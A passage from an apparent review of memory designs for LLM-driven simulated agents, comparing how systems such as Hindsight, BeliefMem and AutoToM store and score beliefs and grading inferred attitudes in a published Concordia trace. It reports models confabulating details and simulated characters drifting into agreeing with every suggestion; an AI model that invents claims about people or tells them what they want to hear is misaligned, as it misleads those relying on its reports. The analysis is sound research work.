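A checker who reads only the direct citations might accept most of these steps. But D is a claim about a whole office, based on three late arrivals by one person. The client visit also counts more than once toward C, because A and B both cite it. A program could follow the stored pointers down to the events and count the distinct ones, and a person could then compare D with the three arrivals directly.

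Even at the bottom of the tree, some entries are not records of events. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each character and split it into starting memories, so the pharmacist John Lin begins with the memory that his neighbour Sam Moore is "a kind and nice man". The same list also includes plans, and a plan for Klaus to read at his desk from nine o'clock is not evidence that he did.

The search ranks entries by the sum of their relevance, importance and recency scores. The recency score falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the entry, so reflections that come up often remain easy to find. Park and colleagues describe no step that withdraws a reflection when later events count against it. Their evaluation measured how believable the agents were, not how often the cited entries support the reflections.

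*Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, adapts the design for a simulation of the television show Survivor, in which GPT-4 plays contestants who vote one another out. Their version lets the model revise old reflections as well as write new ones, so that a search does not return two that conflict. This gives the agent a cleaner prompt, but if the new wording overwrites the old, a checker can no longer see that the agent once concluded something else.

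### Opinions with confidence scores

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hindsight is 20/20* that most memory systems don't clearly separate evidence from inference. Their system, Hindsight, has separate stores for facts about the world, the agent's experiences, summaries of people and things, and opinions. A search can still return an opinion, but with a label that distinguishes it from an event. In the Survivor simulation, a module called Impressions likewise keeps an agent's views of other contestants outside its main memory. Over 23 games, contestants with the module finished no higher than those without it. This is weak evidence about whether the impressions were faithful, since an accurate view of a rival doesn't necessarily win votes.

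In Hindsight, a language model sorts objective memories from opinions, and some interpretation ends up stored as objective. The model condenses each conversation into two to five narrative facts, and the prompt requires it to include emotions, preferences and motives. The prompt for summaries forbids opinions and gives "I believe John is reliable" as an example of what to avoid. Yet one of its examples of a good summary is that John is "detail-oriented and methodical", which generalises about his character just as much. That statement would be stored with the objective summaries, without a confidence score. It would therefore help a checker to have the original conversation as well as the extracted facts.

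Latimer and colleagues define an opinion as

$$o=(t,\,c,\,\tau,\,b,\,\mathcal{E})$$

where $t$ is the statement with a brief rationale, $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is the time at which the agent formed the opinion, $b$ identifies the memory store and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities that the opinion mentions. There is no field for the facts behind the opinion. A checker could use $\mathcal{E}$ to collect everything stored about Dana but would have only the rationale to show which entries the model relied on.

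When a new fact arrives, the program looks for opinions that mention the same entities or have similar wording. The model classifies the fact's bearing on each opinion, and the program adjusts the confidence by a fixed step $\alpha$:

$$c'=\begin{cases}\min(c+\alpha,\,1) & \text{if the fact reinforces the opinion}\\ \max(c-\alpha,\,0) & \text{if it weakens it}\\ \max(c-2\alpha,\,0) & \text{if it contradicts it}\\ c & \text{if it is neutral}\end{cases}$$

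The paper's example begins with the opinion that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science, at a confidence of 0.70. A fact about Python's dominance in machine learning raises this to 0.85, which implies a step of 0.15. Evidence about the strengths of rival languages then lowers it to $0.85-2\times0.15=0.55$, because the rule subtracts two steps for a contradiction. The model also rewrites the opinion as "Python is strong for data science but has trade-offs".

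The score no longer fits the rewritten sentence. The new evidence counts against Python being the best language but supports the claim that Python has trade-offs. The program calculated 0.55 for the old claim and attached it to the new one, so the agent appears unsure of something its record supports well.

Anyone can redo the rule's arithmetic, but every supporting fact counts the same, whether it is a passing remark or a major study. The upper limit also makes the order of the facts matter. Starting from 0.70 with a step of 0.15, three supporting facts followed by a contradiction end at 0.70, because the score reaches the limit after the second fact and the third adds nothing. If the contradiction comes first, the same facts end at 0.85.

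Matching by entity would help in Dana's case. Suppose the worker forms the opinion "Dana is unreliable" at 0.70 and then records five examples of dependable work. A search about lateness would miss them, but the program compares each one with the opinion because they all mention Dana. If the model classifies them all as weakening the opinion, the confidence falls to zero. The outcome could be different if the five examples were already in the store when the worker formed the opinion. Hindsight's search follows links between entries about the same person, so it has a fair chance of finding them then. If it misses them, they won't be considered later, because the update rule applies only to new facts.

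The starting confidence has a weaker basis than the updates. The model first answers a question using the retrieved memories. A second prompt then asks it to extract any opinions from the answer and score its confidence in each. As printed, that prompt contains the question and the answer but none of the memories, so the model has to judge confidence largely from how firm the answer sounds. The prompt also tells the model to skip statements such as "I don't have enough information", so the extracted opinions don't record when the model found too little evidence to form one.

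The agent's settings partly determine how firm its answer sounds. Designers give each agent a score from 1 to 5 each for skepticism, literalism and empathy, and a "bias strength" from 0 to 1 that controls how much those scores matter. At high bias strength, the prompts encourage "stronger, more opinionated language", which could well raise the confidence score even when the evidence hasn't changed.

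The settings can also reverse the opinion. Latimer and colleagues give the example of two agents with the same facts about remote work. The trusting, flexible and empathetic agent calls it a net positive because it saves commuting time and allows self-directed work. The skeptical, literal and detached agent concludes that it puts consistent performance at risk. People with different temperaments disagree in the same way, so the disagreement is not in itself a fault. But each opinion covers only one side, so both would score badly on coverage. A checker also needs to see the settings, because the facts alone cannot explain why an agent holds one opinion and not the other.

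The published evaluation of Hindsight does not test any of this. Latimer and colleagues, three of whom work at Vectorize.io, the company behind the software, ran it on two benchmarks of memory for long conversations. On one of them, LongMemEval, a small open model answered 83.6% of 500 questions correctly with Hindsight and 39.0% with the whole conversation history in its prompt. For these runs they set all three traits to the neutral value of 3 and the bias strength to 0.2, because the benchmarks measure factual recall. An agent could recall every fact about Dana and still form an unfair opinion.

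In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) ran an outside test of Hindsight, alongside their own system, on questions about 81 research papers. With about 30,000 characters of retrieved text allowed per question, Hindsight scored 6.53 out of 10 and a simple similarity search scored 7.25. They think their scoring can't resolve differences smaller than about one point, and this difference is smaller than that. This test also measured recall, not opinions.

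### Keeping rival conclusions

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors that prevent their own correction. Suppose an agent's calls to an online service time out several times, and it stores the conclusion that the service has failed. It then avoids the service and never finds out that the fault was temporary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, would also store the possibility that the service is briefly limiting requests. Later prompts include both conclusions with their scores, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

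BeliefMem groups conclusions by attribute, such as the status of a service or a person's job. In conversations, the model extracts each conclusion with the numbers of the dialogue turns that support it and a rating between 0 and 1 for the strength of the evidence. A new conclusion starts at that rating, except that the program raises anything below 0.7 to 0.7 and lowers anything above 0.9 to 0.9. If later evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports a conclusion with score $p$, the program combines the two by a rule called noisy-OR:

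$$p'=\min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\;0.99\bigr)$$

The score update treats each piece of evidence as having its own chance of establishing the conclusion, which stays unestablished only if every piece fails. If the score is 0.70 and new evidence has strength 0.6, the chance that the earlier evidence and the new evidence both fail is $0.3\times0.4=0.12$, so the new score is 0.88. Scores are capped at 0.99 so that no conclusion becomes certain.

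A conclusion's score changes much more abruptly when a new observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute. The program cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, whatever it was before, and keeps the earlier version as history. In the invented example below, the attribute is Dana's reliability and every event has a strength of 0.6.

| Event (invented) | "Dependable" | "Unreliable" |
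|---|---|---|
| Finishes a report two days early | 0.70 | – |
| Covers for a sick teammate | 0.88 | – |
| Corrects an error in the budget | 0.95 | – |
| Arrives late for a client visit | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Helps a new colleague settle in | 0.70 | 0.25 |

One late arrival outweighs three examples of good work, and the next good deed reverses the ranking again. After the fifth event, "dependable" has the same score as after the first, although four events now support it. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memory systems for flipping between conclusions in much the same way. BeliefMem at least keeps the lower-scoring conclusion, and a checker could see from its stored history that "dependable" once scored 0.95.

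The minimum starting score can also overstate the evidence. A vague remark that the model rates at 0.2 still enters memory at 0.70, so the first thing an agent hears about someone looks fairly well established.

Noisy-OR also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, but two records of the same event are not. Suppose Dana arrives late on Tuesday, and on Thursday a colleague complains to the worker about it. The complaint has its own turn numbers, and Liao and colleagues describe no check for whether two entries concern the same event. If each entry has a strength of 0.6, the complaint raises the confidence in "unreliable" from 0.70 to 0.88, and another retelling raises it to 0.95. An agent that often discussed its grievances could become surer of them without anything new happening. Hindsight's rule has the same weakness, since each retelling could add another step of $\alpha$. In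 BeliefMem, the turn numbers at least let a checker look up both conversations and see that they describe a single late arrival.

Liao and colleagues state that BeliefMem's scores are "not calibrated probabilities". If they were calibrated, about 80% of the conclusions scored 0.8 would be true. The scores start from a language model's rating of the evidence, and those for rival conclusions need not add up to one. They are useful for ranking conclusions, but a score of 0.88 does not mean there is an 88% chance that Dana is dependable.

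In some designs, "confidence" has even less to do with evidence. *SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates political debates among agents whose beliefs are numbers from −1 to 1. At each step, the beliefs of an agent's neighbours influence its own, and an anchor based on its past beliefs or memories pulls them back, with a strength that depends on its personality. Confidence measures how stable the agent's beliefs are, and the program computes it as 1 minus their total change since the previous step. An agent that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 on its only topic has a confidence of 0.7, and one that doesn't move has a confidence of 1, however little it knows.

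Liao and colleagues' experiments show that keeping the alternatives and their scores can help an agent. On LoCoMo, the other conversation benchmark that Latimer and colleagues used, BeliefMem's answers averaged 42.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. This average fell to 28.5 when the program hid the scores from the model and to 22.6 when it kept only the leading conclusion for each attribute. In a separate test with 211 of the benchmark's questions, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7% of cases. The scores could still be poorly calibrated, because this result covers only how they ranked the conclusions. The questions also had known factual answers, whereas several attitudes toward Dana may fit the worker's record equally well.

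### Asking whether the record states the belief

A prompt can begin by asking whether the text states the belief at all, whereas all the designs so far have the model write a conclusion and then add information about it. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a prompt in a system that reads short stories and answers questions about what the characters think. The model must decide whether a character's belief is "clearly stated". If it is, the model copies out the sentence that serves as evidence, and if not, it may return an empty string. The prompt excludes subjective attitudes and the character's actions and remarks.

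The copied sentence is easier to check than a citation number. A program can detect an invented quotation by searching the record for an exact match. A person still has to judge whether the sentence supports the belief. The option to answer "not stated" also matters, since Matyas and colleagues' attitude prompt lacks it.

If this prompt were adapted to attitudes, the office worker's agent might store annoyance at Dana's lateness if an entry explicitly records it, but it would not store "finds Dana unreliable", because no entry contains that judgment. The drawback is that an agent limited to stated attitudes would often have nothing to say about how it feels.

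When a story doesn't state what a character believes, AutoToM has the model propose possible beliefs and then estimates how well each one explains what the character does. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she begins arranging them into a bouquet. Before considering her action, the program assigns a probability of 0.50 that Kavya believes the roses are fresh. Once it includes the action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rises to 0.97. This increase means that the program treated the new information as about 32 times as likely if she believes the roses are fresh as if she believes they are damaged.

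The proposal step would be risky on its own, because its prompt tells the model that the suggestions need not be likely and that it "cannot return nothing". A later step weighs the suggestions against the story, and a designer who borrowed only the first step would be storing guesses. The weighing still relies on the model's own estimates of what is likely, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be inaccurate when several candidate beliefs are similar. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the model it runs on, when used alone. Unlike the stories in those benchmarks, a log of a simulated worker's week doesn't come with correct answers.

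An agent's memory could label each belief as stated or inferred and store a supporting quotation with each stated belief. The quotation would also need a label for its origin. If the prompt accepted attitudes, the model could quote the researchers' hand-written entry about Jin trusting the experimenter, and the quotation would pass an exact match even though nothing in the simulation had led Jin to trust the experimenter.

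## Evidence from reading a published trace line by line

A trace is a copy of the prompts a program sent to the model and the model's answers. Matyas and colleagues print one full trace of their Attitudes component, so a reader can compare each inferred attitude with the memories behind it. The participant is Nigel, a 40-year-old writer sitting in a coffee shop with tea and a book, an hour before his appointment at a research lab.

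Nigel's record has eleven entries. Seven are generated memories of his life between the ages of 6 and 23. The other four record that he lives in the town of Riverbend, that he accepted an invitation to a study, that he is spending a quiet afternoon at his favourite coffee shop, and that his tea is somewhat lukewarm. The model picked three topics from his situation, and the program retrieved three memories for each.

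| Topic | Retrieved memories | Inferred attitude, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Working in a book store and attending writing workshops at 21; dropping out of college at 19; publishing a short story at 23 | Books are valuable to him and essential for expressing himself creatively and for inspiration in his profession |
| Tea | Knocking over a teapot at 6; having tea and a good book today; noticing that the tea is lukewarm | Tea grounds him during quiet, intellectual leisure, but he is acutely sensitive to its physical state and correct handling |
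| Research studies | Accepting the invitation; moving to a new town at 9; asking out his first crush at 16 | Studies are rewarding chances to discover things, and he is inquisitive about them and sees the unfamiliar lab as an exciting and justifiable risk |

The searches returned nine different memories and left out only a school musical and where Nigel lives. With so few memories to choose from, almost every one became evidence about something.

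### Twelve claims and their support

Matyas and colleagues do not grade the trace, so the marks below are one outside reading. A claim is "supported" if the retrieved memories state it or a reader can infer it from them in one ordinary step. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) draw the same line in *The Personalization Mirage* when they judge what chatbots write about their users. A claim is "stretched" if the memories point toward it but it is stronger, broader or more lasting than they justify. It is "unsupported" if they give no basis for it.

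| Topic | Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | He values them | Supported | He is a writer who took a job in a book store |
| Books | They are essential | Stretched | No memory shows that he depends on them |
| Books | They serve his creative expression | Stretched | He writes, but what he published was a magazine story |
| Books | They inspire him professionally | Unsupported | The memory credits the creative people around him |
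| Tea | He enjoys it in quiet moments | Supported | He is doing so now |
| Tea | It grounds him | Unsupported | No memory describes this effect |
| Tea | He is acutely sensitive to its physical state | Stretched | He noticed one lukewarm sip |
| Tea | He is acutely sensitive to its correct handling | Stretched | He had one accident at age 6 |
| Research studies | He is inquisitive about them | Supported | The invitation intrigued him |
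| Research studies | The lab is exciting | Stretched | He once learned that new experiences can be exciting |
| Research studies | They are rewarding | Unsupported | The reward he remembers came from asking someone to a dance |
| Research studies | The lab is a justifiable risk | Unsupported | No memory presents the study as risky |

Three claims are supported, five are stretched and four are unsupported. Precision is 25% (3/12) if only supported claims count, and 67% (8/12) if stretched ones count too.

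### A teapot and a lukewarm sip

When Nigel was six, he knocked over a teapot at a formal family gathering. Nobody was angry, but the conversation stopped and everyone looked at the mess. Thirty-four years later, he noticed that the tea he was sipping was somewhat lukewarm. The model inferred from these events that he "remains acutely sensitive" to the state and handling of tea. "Remains" implies that the sensitivity has lasted since childhood, but no entry from the years between mentions tea. "Acutely" has even less support, because Nigel noticed the temperature and, as far as the record shows, did nothing about it. Someone who doesn't care how tea is served could easily have had both experiences.

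The wording of the teapot memory also differs between the record and the search results. In the full list of memories, the accident leaves Nigel curious about the proper way to "handle himself in formal settings". In the version the search returned, he is self-conscious about the proper way to "handle things in social settings". The search should return a stored entry word for word, and Matyas and colleagues do not explain the difference. "Handle things" leads easily to the "correct handling" of tea, while "handle himself" is about manners, so against the original wording the claim about handling would drop from stretched to unsupported.

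Recent models can also turn a passing remark into a lasting description. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user chatting about an unrelated topic, such as organising a garage, mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Three models recorded this in their notes about the user in every episode, and two others did so in 99% and 78% of episodes. That user had at least described a general tendency, whereas Nigel's record contains no general statement about tea.

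### A house move and a first crush

Only one entry in Nigel's record is about the study. It describes him as "intrigued by the opportunity" and deciding to accept. The other two memories in the prompt each end with a moral, and the model applied both morals to the lab. Nigel learned from moving to a new town that new experiences can be exciting, and from inviting a girl to a school dance that taking risks can lead to great rewards.

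The morals of both memories are only about what *can* happen, but the inferred attitude leaves out the "can". The inference is not absurd, since people do carry lessons from one part of life to another. Both memories also begin with fear, though. Nigel was terrified of being alone in the new town, and he spent weeks agonising over what to say to the girl. "Is nervous about the lab but willing to go" would fit the memories at least as well.

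The search also missed a memory that might have tempered the enthusiasm. Nigel dropped out of college because he "felt stifled by the academic environment", which could affect how he feels about a research lab. The program retrieved this memory in its search on books, probably because it mentions textbooks. As with the office worker and Dana, the prompt left out contrary evidence that was in the record.

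### What the final shortening changed

The model then shortened each attitude to a simple sentence for the action prompt. Nigel now "enjoys tea but is sensitive to how it is handled and served". Removing "acutely" and the claim about grounding is an improvement. But the sentence also omits the tea's physical state, which the lukewarm sip gave some support, and adds serving, which no memory mentions. In the childhood memory, Nigel himself was clumsy, but the new wording could equally refer to how other people handle his tea, so an agent acting on it might complain to the barista.

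The sentence about books calls them "essential for his creative inspiration". It combines creative expression with professional inspiration and keeps the part that the memory attributes to people. It also doesn't mention that Nigel likes reading, although he is enjoying a good book at that moment. The entry that records this appeared in the search results for tea but not for books.

The attitude to research studies lost the most. Nigel now views them as "rewarding and exciting risks", a description that comes from the house move and the crush. It no longer mentions his inquisitiveness, which was the only supported claim, since he was intrigued in the one relevant memory.

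If tea comes up again two minutes later, "acutely sensitive" can still return from the ledger as Nigel's existing attitude.

### Why the attitudes outgrew the memories

The program retrieves three memories whether or not three are relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in chatbot memory systems. When a question was unrelated to the user's earlier conversations, the systems still returned many entries, most of them only weakly similar to the question. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. Attention measures how heavily a model weights each part of its prompt, but high attention to the memories does not prove that they caused the answer.

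A minimum similarity score might have kept the memory of the crush out of the prompt about research. It probably would not have kept out the memory of the teapot, because that memory does resemble a question about tea. Hu and colleagues tested questions that only appeared to concern a user's interests. The retrieved memories were highly similar to the questions but still misled the models.

The way the program generates Nigel's past makes this worse. Six of his seven formative memories end with a lesson he learned, such as that even small successes can lead to big things. The model can apply lessons this general to almost any topic, even when the memory itself is irrelevant.

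The lack of a "no attitude" answer matters most for research studies, because Nigel's record contains so little about them. Survey researchers also question people who may have no attitude to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human judgements used to train language models, describes a 1964 study by Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. This suggests that many had no stable opinion. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. With such an option, the model could have answered that Nigel was curious about this study but that his memories showed no attitude to research studies in general.

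The prompt also requires an attitude "concrete enough to influence Nigel's thoughts and actions". A sensitivity to how tea is served would guide the agent's response to a lukewarm cup more than "enjoys tea" would. The instruction therefore favours extra detail even when the memories don't contain it.

Sun and colleagues found that the amount of unsupported detail depends heavily on the task. They gave 12 models three facts about a person and had another model judge every claim the 12 made. In answers about a birthday gift, 27% of claims went beyond the evidence, compared with 58% in descriptions of the person's home. When they instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a narrower fault than going beyond the evidence, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The gap still suggests that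 asking for reasons alongside each attitude would help reduce unsupported claims.

The model may also tend to write a coherent character. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) found that the false outputs in popular collections of model errors were more story-like and more coherent than the true ones. Nigel's attitudes fit this pattern, because together they portray a recognisable type, the bookish writer who is particular about tea and open to adventure. This tendency is harder to establish from the trace than the other causes, because irrelevant memories and a demand for usable detail could produce the same result.

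The general template bans modal adverbs, but the printed prompt for Nigel's attitudes does not. If the program sent that prompt as printed, the ban cannot explain his attitudes. The model overgeneralised even when told to answer "based solely on these memories", so removing the ban might help in other runs but would not be enough.

### When invented detail is acceptable

One defence of the model is that Nigel is fictional and exists only in eleven short entries. A real man of 40 would have opinions about tea, and an agent that never went beyond its record would imitate him poorly. Sui and colleagues defend model confabulation in general on similar grounds, likening it to the way people use stories to make sense of things.

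How well this defence holds depends on the purpose of the simulation. In their paper on Concordia as a game engine, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish users who want a good story from users who want to model real social processes, and argue that no single scenario can serve both equally well. The fussiness about tea is welcome in a story, but in a model of a psychology experiment it is harmless only if it does not affect what the experiment measures.

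By that test, Nigel's attitude to tea is probably harmless, but his attitude to research studies is a problem because one of the survey questions in the peg-turning experiment is whether the participant would like to take part in a similar study. An agent that already sees studies as rewarding and exciting is likely to say yes whatever happened with the pegs. If the model gave participants in every condition the same enthusiasm, the effect might largely cancel out when researchers compare conditions, but it would still distort the ratings themselves.

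Matyas and colleagues found that background details can affect an experiment. In early runs of a study in which participants expected to eat a worm, everyone started the day at a library. This led some agents to take on academic personas and become very sensitive to research ethics, which interfered with the intended effect.

Designers who want richer characters can write extra details into the starting memories, as Matyas and colleagues do with childhoods. Anyone can then see that the details are premises and check whether they differ between conditions. Making a character richer is no defence for inventing details when the agent represents a real person, because an invented sensitivity is then a false report about that person.

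### How much one trace can show

Matyas and colleagues chose this trace to illustrate how the component works. It shows that overgeneralisation can happen and roughly where it enters, but not how often it happens. The printed version may not be an exact copy of one run, because the teapot memory is reworded, the topic "Scientific research" becomes "Research studies" between two prompts, and the clock goes back from 13:02 to 13:00.

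Other readers could also dispute the marks. Someone might reasonably say that books are essential to any writer, or that a man who has learned to find new experiences exciting will be excited by a lab. Sun and colleagues had a person re-mark 400 claims that their judge model had sorted into four categories, from grounded to fabricated. The person and the model disagreed on 41 claims, and 29 of those disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Disputes about Nigel would probably be similar, such as over whether a claim is stretched or unsupported.

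The shorter examples that Matyas and colleagues print for other participants vary in how closely the attitudes follow the memories. Sandra rates a blender and an art print 7 out of 8, and her attitudes then include that she "loves" high-performance blenders and framed art prints in general. Priya's attitudes mostly restate her memories of the pegs and the money. This may be because the model invents more when the record contains little about a topic, as with Nigel and research studies. Testing this would require running the same prompt on records that differ only in how much they contain about the topic.

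## Evidence from simulation experiments: believable behaviour and reproduced effects

In simulation studies, researchers run many agents and evaluate their behaviour, rather than examining only a single trace. Park and colleagues asked people how believable the behaviour was, and Matyas and colleagues compared it with the results of experiments on people.

### Ranking answers by believability

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two simulated days in the town. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions to surprises and reflections on other people. One was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" Another asked what a character would give an acquaintance for a birthday.

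Each of the 100 evaluators ranked five answers to each of five questions from most to least believable. One answer came from the full design and three from versions that could use less of the memory. The fifth came from a person paid to answer in character after watching a replay of the character's life and reading its memories. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players.

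| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Paid human writer | 22.95 |
| No events, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Under TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the top two designs implies that evaluators would prefer the full design's answer about seven times in ten.

The evaluators judged believability, and the procedure did not require them to check the answers against the character's memory. They could have done so, since they could read all of it, but they had 25 answers to rank in a session of about half an hour that also included a replay.

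The low rating of the human writers is another reason to doubt that the rankings reflected how well answers matched the record. These writers had read the memories, yet evaluators preferred answers from a model that was given the events but no plans or reflections. Carelessness may explain part of this, since four of the 25 writers gave answers so poor that other people had to redo them. Evaluators may also simply like fluent, detailed answers.

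Reflections made some answers more definite. Without them, the character Maria Lopez said she did not know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, although they had talked many times. With them, she suggested books or software for composing music, because he was interested in mathematical composition. If he does have that interest, the second answer makes better use of her record. But evaluators would probably have preferred the confident answer even if the model had invented the interest, so the higher rating does not show that the reflections were faithful to her record.

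### Six answers out of 453

The same study directly checked characters' answers against the record, on a narrow question. The researchers asked every character whether it knew each of the others, then searched the memories of those who said yes. Of 453 answers about knowing other characters, six (1.3%) were hallucinated. The researchers also checked whether characters knew two pieces of news. By the end of the simulation, 13 knew about a Valentine's Day party and eight knew who was running for mayor, and none of them had made up that knowledge.

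This is evidence of faithfulness, and a good result for a 2023 model. However, one log entry is enough to check whether two characters have met. Klaus said that he knew Maria and that they were "close friends". Checking "close" would mean reading all their conversations, and Park and colleagues do not report checking such additions.

Checking only the yes answers also measures precision but not coverage. A painter named Rajiv had heard that Sam was a candidate, but said he had not been following the election closely. Another character, Tom, was unsure whether there would be a party, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The search had returned his memory of that plan but not his memory of hearing about the party.

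The model had more opportunity to invent details in open-ended answers. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, but added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, was an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations", a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Both additions are confabulations, and the second clearly came from the model's training. Isabella's answer would still count as correct in a check of whether she knew about the election. Park and colleagues do not count how often such confabulations occurred.

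Isabella's interests also drifted. While she planned the party, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These ideas did not suit her character, but she rarely said no. When an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she answered, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" The researchers suspect that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, had made the characters too agreeable.

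This attitude might well pass a check against the record. By then her memory contained conversations in which she had welcomed literary suggestions, and an outside observer of the kind Bem described would reasonably conclude that she liked literature. But those conversations were in her record because of the model's tendency to agree. Since an agent's record consists partly of things the model made the agent say, an attitude can match the record and still reflect the model's habits more than the character's.

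Subjective judgement is still the usual test. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on such simulations and found that 15 relied on subjective judgement alone. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability.

### Three experiments first run on people

Matyas and colleagues set a harder test, in which simulated participants had to change their minds under the same conditions as people had. They ran 50 simulations per condition with four designs, which they call actors:

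- The Festinger actor uses the chain that produced Priya's change of mind about the five dollars.
- The Aronson actor has the same Attitudes and Beliefs components, but it counts a conflict only if it threatens the participant's view of themselves as moral or competent.
- The Bem actor has neither component. The model reads the participant's 25 most recent memories and writes what kind of person they show. It then uses this and a summary of the situation to decide what such a person would do.
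- The Minimal actor is a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with none of these steps.

The item-rating experiment follows a 1956 study by Brehm. Participants rate three consumer products from 1 to 8, choose one of two to take home, and rate them all again. In the hard condition, their first ratings of the two products were at most one point apart, and in the easy condition they were at least three points apart. After choosing, people tend to like the chosen product more, as though to justify the choice.

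The boring task is Priya's peg-turning experiment, and the favour pays $5 or $200. A control group agrees to describe the task without pay. Everyone rates their enjoyment from −5 to 5.

The third experiment follows a 1975 study by Comer and Laird. Participants learn that they must eat a dead earthworm and wait alone with it for ten minutes. The experimenter then apologises for a mistake and lets them choose between eating the worm and measuring it. Most people in the original study ate it anyway, apparently because they had come to terms with it while waiting. Participants in the simulated comparison group know from the start that they can choose.

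| Measure | People | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, low pay | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, high pay | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, no pay | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
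| Ate the worm after expecting to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The three theory-based actors all reproduce the direction of the human effects, but the gap between hard and easy choices is larger than in people. It was 0.39 points in people and 1.03, 1.26 and 1.95 points in the Festinger, Aronson and Bem actors. The Bem actor also came to like its chosen product less after an easy choice. Brehm found that people also lowered their ratings of the product they had rejected, but the published simulation results cover only the chosen one.

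Matyas and colleagues write that the Minimal actor shows no attitude change in any condition. But in the boring task, it rated the pegs 0.40 without pay, 1.15 with the smaller payment and 1.33 with the larger one. This looks like ordinary pleasure at being paid rather than dissonance, since the rating rose with the payment.

Participants also rated how much they would like to take part in a similar study, on a scale from −5 to 5. Human participants were most willing after low pay (1.20) and least willing in the control group (−0.62). The Festinger actor's ratings followed the same order with smaller differences, and the Aronson actor's ratings reversed it. Nigel's enthusiasm for research studies could have inflated these ratings, but the Festinger actor's average across the three conditions was only 0.18. If other participants began with similar enthusiasm, it had little visible effect.

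Two other questions, on how much participants had learned and how scientifically important the study was, supposedly used a scale from 0 to 10. People's averages ranged from 2.80 to 6.45, but the simulated averages ranged from −0.62 to 1.39, and a negative average is impossible on that scale. The paper does not explain this. The model may have answered on a different scale, or the figures may be changes from an earlier rating. If the enjoyment ratings were processed the same way, their closeness to the 1959 figures may be partly accidental, and the order of the conditions is the more reliable result.

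### A good fit without inferred attitudes

The Bem actor fits the human data about as well as the other two. Its enjoyment ratings differ from people's by 0.15 points on average, compared with 0.41 for the Festinger actor and 0.46 for the Aronson actor. It also comes closest in the worm experiment and does worse only on the products.

So an actor can reproduce these effects without inferring any attitude to the pegs, the money or the worm. The Festinger actor does infer attitudes, but reproducing the effects does not show whether those attitudes were accurate or influenced its behaviour.

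The Bem actor does infer what type of person a participant is. In a printed example, a participant named Rory has finished the peg task and agreed to lie about it for 200 dollars. From this the model infers that he is the type of person who would follow instructions carefully, persevere through a tedious task and "accept a financial incentive to lie about his opinion". The program stores these statements in his memory. Each one generalizes from a single laboratory visit to a lasting disposition, which the Beliefs prompt in the other actors forbids. The Bem actor, which has the best fit in two of the three experiments, therefore relies on statements that a strict faithfulness check would probably reject.

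### What the researchers had to change

Matyas and colleagues also used the human results to guide the design. They kept revising the theory-based actors and their surroundings "until their decision logic successfully reproduced known empirical effects", so agreement with those effects is weak evidence that the actors would predict anything new. The researchers do not report how many versions they tried, or a test on an experiment they had not used for tuning.

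In the early failed runs, many participants did not find the pegs boring, because they treated the task as meditation or as a test of concentration. Preventing this took three changes together. The experimenter now explains that the task does not test skill or focus, the action prompt calls for a "simple action", and the script inserts the memory of boredom that Priya's attitudes restated.

Another problem was that participants agreed to the favour because the experimenter seemed stressed and needed help, so the payment hardly mattered. To address this, the researchers repeated in the memories how large or small the payment seemed.

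In the product study, participants often chose an item meant to be undesirable, such as a wooden spoon or a toy horse, over a smart speaker, for reasons such as surveillance or the faults of capitalism. The experimenter now defines desirability as "net usefulness", and participants also receive a memory of finding the experimenter trustworthy. Some participants objected to eating the worm, citing animal welfare and research ethics, while others saw it as an adventure. Some also resented being left alone until the researchers presented the wait as a formal part of the study.

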